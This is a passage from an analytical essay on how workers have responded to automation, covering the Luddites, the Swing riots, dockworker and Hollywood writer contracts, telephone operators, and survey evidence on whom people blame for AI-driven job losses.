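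Soldiers had a more direct effect. Hobsbawm puts their number at 12,000, more than Wellington had taken to fight the French in 1808. Randall cites an estimate of about 35,000, including local militias. The army's commander in the north marched some 7,000 men through Manchester as a show of strength, sent out night patrols, and used spies to infiltrate Luddite groups. Magistrates arrested suspects in large numbers and probably tortured some of them. In January 1813 a special court at York tried more than 60 men. It acquitted 30 and had others hanged, including three for Horsfall's murder.

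The timing suggests that troops and fortified mills did much to end the campaign. Machine-breaking had largely stopped in all three regions by the end of April 1812, as more soldiers arrived and the remaining targets became too dangerous to attack. Economic relief can't explain this, because people were still rioting over food prices that month. The executions came too late to explain it either, although Randall reports that historians agree the wider threat from the Luddites lasted until the hangings of 1813.

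But the Yorkshire croppers had also run out of easy targets, since most of the small workshops no longer had a shearing frame. In Nottinghamshire, attacks had subsided after the hosiers offered better pay, then resumed when many hosiers ignored the agreement. The knitters may therefore have turned to petitioning in the spring of 1812 out of hope as well as fear. The Lords rejected their bill in July. Because the government sent troops to every disturbed region, nobody can compare these places with one where it left the Luddites alone.

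Repression also changed what the remaining Luddites did. In the north, they turned from breaking machines to stealing weapons, and some plotted against the government. Randall argues that military pressure drove the movement underground and made it more desperate. Isolated attacks on machinery continued into 1816, when a group destroyed lace machines in Loughborough.

### Captain Swing

Farm labourers carried out the largest campaign of machine-breaking. They attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Labourers had done this by beating the crop with a hinged stick called a flail, and the work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. Labourers in East Anglia broke threshing machines in 1816 and again in 1822, when courts tried nearly 120 men, two of whom were executed.

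In August 1830 a gang in the Elham Valley in Kent began destroying machines whose owners had ignored its warnings. A court gave the first men it tried only four days in prison. Griffin argues that workers elsewhere took this sentence as a vindication, and the riots spread across southern and eastern England. Threatening letters were signed "Swing", the name of an invented leader. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials as well as machine-breaking.

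Low wages, a poor harvest, stingy poor relief and news of revolution in France all contributed to the riots. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tried to measure how much the machines contributed. No census of threshing machines existed, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers published between 1800 and July 1830. They found 549 relevant advertisements, either for farms with a threshing machine or from manufacturers who listed their customers. They added machines recorded in official surveys of agriculture and matched the results to riots in 9,674 parishes, the smallest units of local government.

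Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. When Caprettini and Voth controlled for population, the share of farm workers, the distance to the first riots and other differences, each additional machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots, compared with an average of 0.3 riots per parish.

This association does not prove that the machines caused the riots. Harsh employers might have bought machines and also provoked unrest in other ways, which would make the effect look too large. Farmers who feared a riot might also have avoided buying machines, which would make the effect look too small.

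Caprettini and Voth dealt with this by using an instrument, meaning something that affects riots only by changing how many machines a parish has. They chose the share of a parish's soil that was heavy clay. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British clay was usually too wet and hard to work for wheat to grow well. Parishes with more clay therefore had less reason to adopt the machines, whatever their farmers and labourers were like.

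A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a parish with none, after controls, and 0.218 fewer riots. If soil affected riots only through machines, dividing one number by the other gives the effect of a machine:

0.218 fewer riots / 0.034 fewer machines = 6.4 riots per machine

Adding controls for region raises the estimate slightly, to 6.6. Both estimates are at least about 16 times the simple association, which is too large to take literally. One reason they are so large is that newspapers missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, or about one in nine. If the data missed machines at the same rate everywhere, each recorded machine would stand for about nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. This rough estimate is much easier to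 believe.

The more serious risk is that soil affected riots in another way. Wheat parishes might have had larger farms or worse relations between farmers and labourers. Caprettini and Voth checked for some such differences and found that heavy soil was unrelated to population density, the share of farm workers, spending on the poor or the number of riots before 1830. The check on earlier riots offers limited reassurance, because their newspaper search found only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines in the seven decades before Swing. It also could not detect a problem that arose only in 1830. For example, if that year's poor harvest damaged wheat most, labourers in wheat parishes would have had another reason to riot.

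The spread of riots between parishes also complicates the estimate. Parishes near the first riots in Kent saw more unrest, so a machine in one village could lead to unrest in the next. The study provides strong evidence that threshing machines increased rioting, but weak evidence for any particular number of riots per machine.

### Other work and common land

Caprettini and Voth also asked why only some labourers who faced a threshing machine rioted. They split the parishes in half by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the closer half, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong. Labourers there could more easily leave for a job in town, and Caprettini and Voth think many left instead of protesting.

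Enclosure had the opposite effect. It turned common land, where labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep, into private fields, which left them more dependent on wages. Machines were much more strongly associated with riots where landowners had enclosed more land.

These two results are less secure than the main one. The instrument is too weak to use when the parishes are split in half, so Caprettini and Voth relied on simple associations and called the results suggestive. Parishes near towns also differed from remote ones in many ways besides the availability of jobs. Still, both results suggest that machines caused more unrest where labourers had no other way to support themselves.

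The 80 clerks in the earlier example, who found other work at lower pay, are more like the labourers who lived near a town. Caprettini and Voth point out that threshing was an extreme case. The threshing machine took away the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties and created no new skilled jobs for them. More recent automation has mostly been gradual and has affected smaller groups, which may be why it has caused so little unrest. Berger expects AI to displace one occupation at a time, which would resemble the Swing riots less than a sudden collapse of work in one region would.

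### What the riots changed

The government punished the rioters heavily. Courts heard 1,976 cases across all the affected counties, resulting in 644 prison sentences, 505 transportations and 19 executions, according to figures Griffin takes from Hobsbawm and George Rudé. Judges passed many more death sentences than the government carried out. Caprettini and Voth give a total of 252, while Griffin counts 227 at the special courts for five counties.

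Even so, the labourers may have come closer to stopping the threshing machine than the Luddites came to stopping theirs. Hobsbawm judged the labourers' machine-breaking the most effective of all because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale, although wage rises soon disappeared. Griffin says that in many districts the machines were not in general use again until the early 1840s. Neither historian can say how much of the delay was due to fear. Some farmers had never been keen on the machines, and in 1830 a few left them out in the open for the crowd to destroy.

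*Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the working paper that preceded the 2020 article, reported that adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in areas with riots. This claim does not appear in the abstract or main text of the 2020 article. A delay of about ten years in the use of threshing machines has reasonable support from historians, but the claim that invention slowed for decades is not an established result.

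The riots may also have helped to change who governed Britain. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck used the same record of riots as Caprettini and Voth in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015). They found that constituencies with riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. The Reform Act of 1832 then gave seats in Parliament to growing industrial towns and extended the vote to more middle-class men. On this reading, violence by people without a vote persuaded some voters that reform was safer than revolution.

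Farm labourers still could not vote after 1832, and Parliament soon made their position worse by making poor relief, the country's main form of compensation for lost work, harsher. Many of the Swing rioters had demanded more generous relief, and crowds in Hampshire had wrecked two workhouses. Parishes had been able to give money to poor people in their own homes, including labourers who had work but earned too little. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, passed within four years of the riots, grouped parishes into larger unions and sought to end such payments to people who were fit to work. To get relief, they would have to enter a workhouse, where conditions were meant to be worse than those of the poorest independent labourer.

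### Did the rioters hate the machines?

Griffin concludes that machine-breaking was only rarely a gut reaction to a new technology. Some workers did sound as if they hated the machines. As the Elham gang broke a threshing machine, one man reportedly shouted "Kill her!" But threshing machines had been at work in West Sussex for nearly 40 years before crowds there attacked them in 1830. If labourers had hated the machines themselves, they would probably have acted sooner. By 1830, work had become scarce and poor relief meaner. Gangs that broke machines usually demanded higher wages as well, and often asked for payment for the "work" of breaking them.

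One way to tell whom people blame is to ask whether a share of the gains would calm them. The Nottinghamshire knitters stopped breaking frames when hosiers promised to pay the old prices and started again when the promises failed, so their quarrel was with the hosiers.

The croppers are a more troubling precedent. Their employers could not have bought them off with a better piece rate, because the shearing frame took over their whole task. The croppers did not hate machinery in general, and when they could no longer reach the frames, they tried to kill the mill owners. But they had good reason to want that particular machine destroyed, whoever owned it, unless someone could offer them another way to earn a living.

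## When did workers bargain over machines instead?

By 1812 the mill owners of Yorkshire could install shearing frames without the croppers' consent, so the croppers had nothing to bargain with. Some later workers, including dockworkers and screenwriters, had leverage and signed contracts that settle which machines an employer may use and what the workers get in return. Such a contract can ban a machine, allow it only under certain conditions, or allow it in exchange for payment.

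### The West Coast docks

Loading a ship by hand took large gangs, and by the 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had won detailed rules for the work on the US West Coast. A sling could lift no more than 2,100 pounds. Eight men usually staffed a ship's hold, and according to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, four often worked while the other four played cards. Goods that arrived on a pallet had to touch the dock, where dockworkers might take the load apart and stack it again.

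Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports that union leaders decided informally in 1957 to let employers buy out these rules, which the leaders regarded as their members' property. Trucks and railways were taking cargo from coastal ships, and the leaders feared that the government might otherwise step in and leave them with a worse settlement.

The union's president, Harry Bridges, negotiated the deal with the employers' association. The opening clause of the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) removed rules that kept employers from changing their methods or using "labor-saving devices". It banned no machines, but the union kept a few limits. For instance, employers could not overload an individual worker, and four men had to stay in the hold for general cargo. If the two sides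 disagreed about how many men a new method needed, everyone had to keep working with the employer's number until an arbitrator decided. Employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 for each day of a stoppage that broke the agreement.

In return, employers paid a fixed $5 million a year for five and a half years, plus $1.5 million from an earlier arrangement, for a total of $29 million. By Keesling's figures, $5 million was about 5% of what employers spent on dock labour in 1960. Carlsson, who is critical of the deal, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million, which would mean that workers received about one-seventh of the savings. He doesn't show how he reached that estimate. If it is even roughly right, the deal easily passed the Kaldor-Hicks test, and the contract required employers to share part of their gain with workers.

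The money funded a guaranteed weekly income and early retirement, with $7,920 for each man over 62. The income guarantee applied only if new methods reduced the available work, not if trade fell.

Only "present fully registered" dockworkers and clerks, known as "A" men, could draw on the fund. The "B" men were partially registered and came second in the queue for work. They received welfare and holiday benefits but nothing from the fund, as the encyclopedia article *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960* explains. Future dockworkers got nothing from it either. More than a third of voters opposed the deal, and younger men criticised it sharply. Eric Hoffer, a writer then working on the docks, said his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" conditions that an earlier one had handed down.

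Keesling's figures show what happened to work and output on the docks:

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Cargo (millions of tons) | Tons per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 19.9 | 0.84 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 26.7 | 1.10 |
| 1970 | 19.7 | 39.5 | 2.01 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 56.5 | 4.70 |

Employment held up at first because trade was growing, partly due to the Vietnam War. Few men seem to have needed the income guarantee, and $13 million remained in the fund in 1966. The union shared out most of it in bonuses of $1,200 and accepted a new contract with larger retirement payments but no guarantee. Containers then spread, and hours of work fell by half between 1969 and 1977, so the dockworkers needed the guarantee a few years after giving it up.

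In 1971 the dockworkers began a strike that lasted 134 days, with a pause under a court order. Their demands included control of container work and a new income guarantee. The settlement guaranteed them 36 hours' pay a week, financed by a royalty of $1 on each ton of container cargo loaded or unloaded within 50 miles of a port. This was a better design than the fixed sum of 1960, because employers paid more as they used more containers.

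The 1971 strike was the union's first major one since 1948. The ports had already been fairly peaceful for 12 years before the 1960 deal, so the deal can't fully explain the 11 years of peace that followed. The productivity figures don't isolate the deal's effect either. Containers would have raised output per hour under almost any contract, though the old rules on handling pallets would have wasted much of the benefit.

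### The East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union for the East and Gulf Coasts, resisted the machines much harder. In October 2024, 45,000 of its members struck for three days. Fortune (2025) reported that they suspended the strike once employers agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The suspension depended on a settlement over automation by 15 January.

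Even with a 62% pay rise, the union did not consent to new machines. It wanted contract wording that, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024), would have stopped ports from installing more of the semi-automated equipment already used in Virginia and New Jersey. *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024) describes how the union halted the talks over this issue in November. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, complained that day that the union wanted to restrict technology some ports had used for nearly two decades (USMX, 2024). The two sides settled in January, and nearly 99% of union voters approved the contract, according to Fortune (2025).

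USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs until September 2030, bans "fully-automated" terminals and equipment, meaning those "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated cranes for loading ships. Before introducing other new technology, an employer must agree with the union on staffing and job protection or complete a procedure that ends with an arbitrator. This procedure lasts about seven months plus the hearing if every stage takes its full time. The West Coast deal of 1960, by contrast, let employers use a new method while the two sides argued about it.

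An employer who breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers. The union may also withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation. Under older arrangements, employers also pay royalties on container cargo that ILA members did not pack or unpack, including three royalties of $1 a ton that date from 1960, 1971 and 1977.

The rules for stacking cranes in container yards show how much automation the limit still allows. An operator may control a crane remotely, but each new crane needs its own operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* points out that this still takes less labour than conventional equipment, and that the Port of Virginia intends to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116. Employers reply that such cranes create work. USMX's *Port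 Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing them, and hours worked rose equally. The two claims could both be true. On the West Coast in the early 1960s, each ton took less labour, but tonnage grew fast enough to keep people employed.

The contract also lets the union demand an independent audit of whether new technology performs as the employer said it would. Here workers who feared for their jobs obtained closer supervision of machines, the opposite of what the claim about hostility and oversight predicts.

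### Hollywood's writers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of US film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. Under the resulting contract, text from an AI system does not count as a writer's work, so a studio cannot hand a writer an AI draft and pay only the lower rate for a rewrite. The studio must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. It cannot require writers to use AI, though they may choose to if the studio consents.

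The next contract, in April 2026, came within weeks and without a strike, which Fortune (2026) called a surprise. About 90% of voters approved it, according to the WGA (2026). The contract keeps the 2023 protections and requires studios to tell the guild in writing if they sell an outside company the right to train a commercially available AI system on members' scripts, according to the guild's summary for members (WGA, 2026). The guild can then ask for a meeting.

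In the contract text from the WGA (2026), the required meeting covers "remuneration, if any", but the clause sets no price. The duty to meet applies only to licences for a "non-affiliated third party", which seems to leave out a studio that trains its own system.

The guild concentrated on its health fund in 2026 and won $280 million in new contributions from the companies. The industry had contracted, leaving fewer jobs, and medical costs had risen steeply. The guild did not blame AI for the contraction, but the lost jobs show a limit of its AI clauses, which protect the pay and credit of writers a studio hires but don't require the studio to hire anyone.

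### The telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, faced far less conflict when it replaced a huge number of operators with machines. The operators, nearly all young women, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs did this work in 1920. Dial telephones let callers connect local calls themselves.

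In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied the change by comparing cities, since it reached them at different times. They dated each city's conversion from company records and a review of more than 26,000 local newspaper pages. They then used census records from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 smaller cities that had converted by 1940 with almost 2,600 that had not. Employment had followed similar paths in both groups before conversion, so a gap that opened afterward was probably caused by it. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city converted.

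Feigenbaum and Gross wanted to find out what happened to the women who already had these jobs, but many changed their surnames when they married. To follow them, they used family trees from a genealogy website whose users had linked their ancestors to census records. This gave them a sample of about 27,000 operators. They compared each operator with similar working women from her neighbourhood, and also compared operators in converted cities with those in cities that still relied on switchboards.

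Operators over 25 lost the most. Conversion made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later. Among operators of all ages who still had a job then, it raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points.

Women who reached working age after conversion did better. Their employment rate did not measurably fall, though the 95% margin of error includes a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs. For every 1,000 young women with jobs, there were 15 fewer operators, but about 5 more typists and secretaries and 8 more waitresses. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. New jobs made up for less of the loss in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

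The operators knew how to organise. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators*, on the labour history blog Solidarities, describes a union movement that began in Boston. But they seem not to have mounted a sabotage campaign against the dial equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross measured jobs, not protest, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances.

Few operators stayed long. Turnover was up to 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, and preparing an exchange for dialling took two or three years. If 40% of 100 operators left each year, only about 22 would remain after three years. A company that filled the gaps with temporary staff would have had few permanent operators to dismiss. The women who had meant to make a career of the job were a minority, and they bore much of the loss.

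Many also found other work. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company, though many had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find them jobs.

The change was also slow. Only 32% of the company's telephones had dials by 1930, and the last exchanges converted in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross's companion study, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attributes the delay to the links between call switching and almost all of AT&T's other operations, which the company had to reorganise first. Meanwhile the network kept growing. *Telephone Operators*, an article on the engineering history wiki ETHW, says the number of AT&T operators peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s, three decades after the company began to replace them.

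### What made a bargain possible

A few cases from different centuries can suggest why some workers bargain and others break machines, but they can't prove an explanation. Legal unions probably matter because an employer who pays for cooperation needs someone who can promise it. The ILWU could promise more than five years of work under the new rules and accept a penalty if its members broke that promise. In Britain, unions were illegal from 1799 to 1824, and the Nottinghamshire knitters had no lawful way to hold the hosiers to their agreement. But legality alone was not enough, since farm labourers still had hardly any unions when the Swing riots began, six years after unions became legal.

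The workers also need control of a bottleneck, something the employer cannot do without and cannot quickly replace. Dockworkers have one because ships have to unload somewhere, and a union that covers a whole coast leaves few alternatives. The ILA won its pay rise in three days. The writers took 148 days, partly because studios could carry on for months with finished scripts and old programmes. Telephone operators controlled a bottleneck only until their exchange converted.

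To bargain over machines, employers need profits to share and some protection against rivals who don't share theirs. The hosiers had neither in 1811, because trade was bad and those who paid the old prices had to compete with others who paid less. The Pacific Maritime Association and USMX each negotiate for a large group of employers, so a company that honours the contract doesn't have to worry that a neighbouring terminal is paying less.

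Workers who can leave for other jobs have less reason to fight. This makes violence less likely, but it doesn't make a bargain more likely. The telephone operators fit this pattern, as did the English labourers who lived near factory towns.

Bargaining and the availability of other jobs also protect different people. The 1960 contract protected men who already worked on the docks, while later applicants faced a shrinking trade. Dial telephones hurt the women who already worked as operators, but later applicants found work elsewhere. AI so far seems to affect mainly young applicants. A contract like the 1960 one would do little for them because they haven't been hired yet, so they depend on growth in other occupations.

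### Clerks, programmers, translators and freelancers

The 80 clerks in the earlier example work for an employer with a gain to share, but they are unlikely to have a union, since only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one. Their control of a bottleneck is also temporary. While the office prepares the change, it needs them to keep the work going and explain unusual cases to whoever sets up the software. Once the system works, a strike would do the office little harm. Government clerks are in a better position to bargain, because about a third of US public employees are union members and a public office is less likely to lose its customers to a cheaper rival.

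Programmers often work for very profitable firms, and some know things about an old system that nobody has written down. That gives an individual a good deal of leverage, but it doesn't help programmers as a group unless they act together, and few have a union. Their employer may also be able to move the work abroad, which a port operator can't do with a dock. Their main protection has been the ease of finding another job, which young programmers appear to be losing.

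Translators have a weaker bargaining position. Many are self-employed, and an agency can send the next document to someone in another country. Agencies compete on price, so much of the saving from AI probably goes to their customers, which leaves little to bargain over. Sworn translators have some leverage where a court requires their signature.

Freelancers also face a legal obstacle. The US law that protects collective bargaining excludes independent contractors, and those who agree on a minimum rate may be breaking competition law. In 2022 the European Union relaxed its approach to such agreements for many self-employed people who work alone. Workers on short-term projects can still form a union, as Hollywood's writers have, but studios hire those writers as employees under an industry-wide contract. Most freelancers have no such contract and no shared workplace. The Nottinghamshire knitters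 were scattered too, but they lived in one county and worked for the same hosiers. A translator in Lisbon and another in Manila who lose the same client to AI may never learn of each other, which makes both strikes and riots hard to organise.

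## Whom do people blame when AI threatens their income?

A translator who loses a client to AI could blame the client, the AI company, cheaper rivals abroad, the government or the software itself. Researchers have mostly measured blame indirectly, by asking people who will gain and lose from AI or which policies they want in response.

### Expected winners and losers

In November 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on wages, prices, hiring and the quality of goods. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three other researchers, sorts the respondents using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions similarly.

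*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes the four groups that the method produced. "Substituters" expect AI to replace workers, and "Complementers" expect it to make workers better at their jobs. "Skeptics" doubt that AI will do what its makers promise, and "Uncertains" have no settled view. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reports that Substituters slightly outnumbered Complementers and worried that companies would benefit while workers were left behind.

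That worry suggests anger at firms, but the policies Substituters preferred are harder to interpret. They were more likely to support taxes on automation and strict regulation of AI, but also limits on immigration, which would not stop firms from buying AI systems. Some may have reasoned that if AI leaves fewer jobs, fewer people should compete for them. Others may simply have held their party's usual views, since Substituters leaned Republican and Complementers leaned Democratic.

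Substituters also preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly thought that technology would complement workers, and favoured long-term measures. The constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers, and wanted protection from short-term harm. Voters who want protection but are offered a training course have a reason to blame the government as well as AI.

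Workers whose jobs AI can do are not always worried about it. Lall (2026) found in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* that people in occupations exposed to AI in Western Europe were less likely than others to support redistribution, left-wing parties or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. His explanation is that many of them expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. If so, exposure to AI could make some workers defend the present distribution of income.

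Exposure is a poor guide to what any individual expects, though. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025), 24% of the British workers surveyed expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to win, and their answers only partly matched expert ratings of their occupations. The two groups supported redistribution to a similar degree but disagreed about immigration and about spending on education and training. The similar support for redistribution suggests that those who expected to lose did not mainly blame the owners of AI for taking an unfair share, since that should have made them keener on redistribution than those who expected to win.

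The polling company Opinium carried out a later British survey in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Respondents expected investors and large companies to benefit most from AI, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies*. Some 53% supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, to fund retraining, and two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development. Respondents treated AI as something that companies do, which fits the rival view that anger stays directed at owners and strengthens the demand for control.

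### Political messages and petitions

People may hold these opinions without acting on them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Each respondent read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none, assigned at random. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and support for AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two.

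Among the 3,304 people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 24% expected it to increase them. Only 24% could say that language models such as ChatGPT work by prediction, even though a correct answer could earn them money. But 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and 45% said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, whose texts matched the three statements.

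The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced that willingness by 3 points and the balanced statement by 3.5. The statements mostly weakened people's existing beliefs, whereas on many political issues people become more divided when politicians talk about them. Among those still willing to sign, the optimistic and balanced statements increased support for the balanced petition.

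Willingness to sign the petition was also a poor predictor of signing it. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign and about 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those willing. Some of this gap is due to the survey's design, because the polling company allowed a link to the petition only on the last screen, when many people had probably lost interest. Still, signing a petition is far easier than striking or protesting.

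Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why parties had said so little about AI. A party that campaigns on a divisive issue hopes to win committed supporters, and AI did not seem to produce them. But their experiment measured the effect of a paragraph of a politician's words on people who mostly still had their jobs. The effects on policy views had vanished when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, and losing a job could have a more lasting effect. Reactions also differed between groups, and the statements pushed people further apart if they were highly exposed to AI, disliked technology, were over 65, or were outside work, education and training. A small minority could be enough to carry out sabotage or intimidation, so the average response of 11,418 people gives only limited reassurance.

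Direct experience of what AI can do seems to have more effect. Battiston and colleagues cite an experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed workers' support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This complicates the test proposed earlier, of whether a share of the gains would calm people. Workers who want a tax or a rule to slow the technology may want to keep their work, as the Yorkshire croppers did, and a payment may not satisfy them. But they are asking the government to restrain employers, which is very different from treating the AI system as an enemy.

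Both large surveys are also old by the standards of AI. They date from late 2023 and late 2024, when few people had seen an AI agent do a whole job. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a new project by Magistro that will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months. No dataset has yet tracked how these beliefs change.

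### Blame directed at immigrants and foreign workers

Before the recent wave of AI, workers who lost out to machines often supported politicians who promised to act against foreigners. In 2021 the grocery chain Kroger opened a warehouse in Ohio where more than a thousand robots packed orders. A union leader complained, but neither workers nor politicians campaigned against it. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*, contrast this with the furnace maker Carrier's plan to move jobs abroad, which became a major issue in Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Yet automation accounts for more lost jobs in the United States than moving work abroad does.

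Baccini and colleagues argue that people react to who gains as well as to who loses. Offshoring benefits foreign workers, who are an identifiable group, while a robot belongs to no nation or ethnic group that could rise at others' expense. They tested this by describing layoffs to 3,505 US citizens and varying the cause. Participants' demands for a populist response were weaker when the layoffs were due to technology than when they were due to offshoring. In the offshoring case, those who believed that offshoring hit white workers hardest were the most likely to want a radical leader. This belief made no such difference when technology was the cause.

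The argument may apply less well to AI than to warehouse robots, because AI has made a few companies and their founders rich and famous. That gives voters winners they can identify and resent, though these are people rather than AI systems.

Other researchers have asked whether the threat of automation makes people more hostile to foreigners. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large national survey, workers in occupations at high risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration. This pattern also held among workers in fields that imports barely affect, such as teaching and restaurant service, who had little direct reason to fear trade. When asked to name the country's most important problem, respondents mentioned automation or technology in only three of 3,650 answers.

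An association like this can't show that fear of machines causes hostility to foreigners, so Wu (2023) ran an experiment in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*. She argues that Americans view technology favourably, so when they fear for their jobs, they look for another policy instead of restricting machines. They see restrictions on outsiders as a way to protect domestic wages and employment.

Explaining what AI does to jobs may have little effect on whom people blame. The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments in which she made people aware of automation. Their views on immigration and trade did not change, even when they saw evidence that automation threatened jobs far more, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that this awareness also did not increase support for policies that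 would prepare workers for new technology.

*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, by Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz of Northwestern University, reports the largest set of psychological studies, 12 in all with 31,581 participants. Seven used surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017. People who thought automation harmed workers tended to view immigrants more negatively. The link remained after Gamez-Djokic and Waytz adjusted for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as inflation and offshoring, so it doesn't simply reflect general anxiety about work.

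In the final study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, participants imagined a company that had to cut costs and decided what percentage of different kinds of workers to lay off. Those who read that the company was adopting technology to automate many tasks chose to lay off a larger share of immigrants than those who read that it was restructuring. Participants could divide the layoffs among workers but could not reject the technology, so their choices show whom they would protect from automation, not whether they also blamed the technology.

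*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) examines how exposure to robots affects voting. A person's current job is a misleading measure of exposure, because a welder displaced by robots may now have a delivery job that no robot threatens. The study therefore estimates which occupations each person would probably have held in the labour market before automation, and combines this with how easily machines could do the work in those occupations and how fast robots were spreading in that person's country.

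More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right, even after controls for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, cultural traditionalism and exposure to globalisation. Blame directed at foreigners may therefore be only part of the reason. A related working paper by Anelli uses the spread of robots in other countries as an instrument, much as Caprettini and Voth used clay soil. It finds that exposure reduced people's satisfaction with their government and with democracy, and their confidence that they could influence politics. This may be another part of the reason, since people who feel this way might vote for any party that attacks the establishment.

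Not all the evidence points to a cultural shift to the right. *Automation and political realignment* (2025), which followed British people from 1991 to 2008, found no significant turn toward authoritarian values among workers in routine jobs. Stanig told PsyPost, in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspects the decline of unions helps explain why economic distress turned into support for the right. That would fit the history of the docks, where a strong union gave workers a way to bargain and a reason to direct their demands at employers.

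It is uncertain whether AI will repeat this pattern. Lall found the opposite association for AI, with lower support for the populist right in exposed occupations. The people now most exposed are often office workers with degrees, whereas industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers. Magistro and colleagues also describe a proposal by Canada's Parti Québécois to use automation and robots instead of immigrant workers. A voter who accepts that idea would see machines as a way to keep foreign workers out. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, a later article by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, compared views of AI and globalisation directly through a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. People supported AI more than globalisation and found it less threatening, although their support fell when AI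 came with job losses.

### The accountability gap

Immigrants are a convenient target partly because people can see them. In *Beyond Misuse*, an article in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that AI makes the people responsible for harm unusually hard to see, a problem he calls the accountability gap. For example, an algorithm might refuse someone's benefits claim because of design choices made months earlier by engineers who knew nothing about that person. An official then passes on the result, and nobody appears to have made the decision.

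In his account, when nobody is clearly responsible, people direct their anger at whatever represents the system and is within reach, such as a company's chief executive, a researcher, a local politician who approved a data centre, or the data centre itself. If executives hire guards, an attacker may choose a researcher on an open campus instead. This could explain why attackers in April 2026 targeted a councillor's home as well as Sam Altman's.

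According to Veilleux-Lepage, AI's rapid spread widens the gap because courts, regulators and welfare offices take years to adapt. People whom AI harms quickly may find that no institution is ready to hear their complaint. Researchers who study political violence consider the feeling that legitimate channels are closed an important step from grievance to violence.

The argument is plausible, but it fits some losses much better than others. For the 80 dismissed clerks there is hardly any gap, because they know their employer made the decision. The argument better fits the young applicant with 200 unanswered applications, whose case is probably more typical so far.

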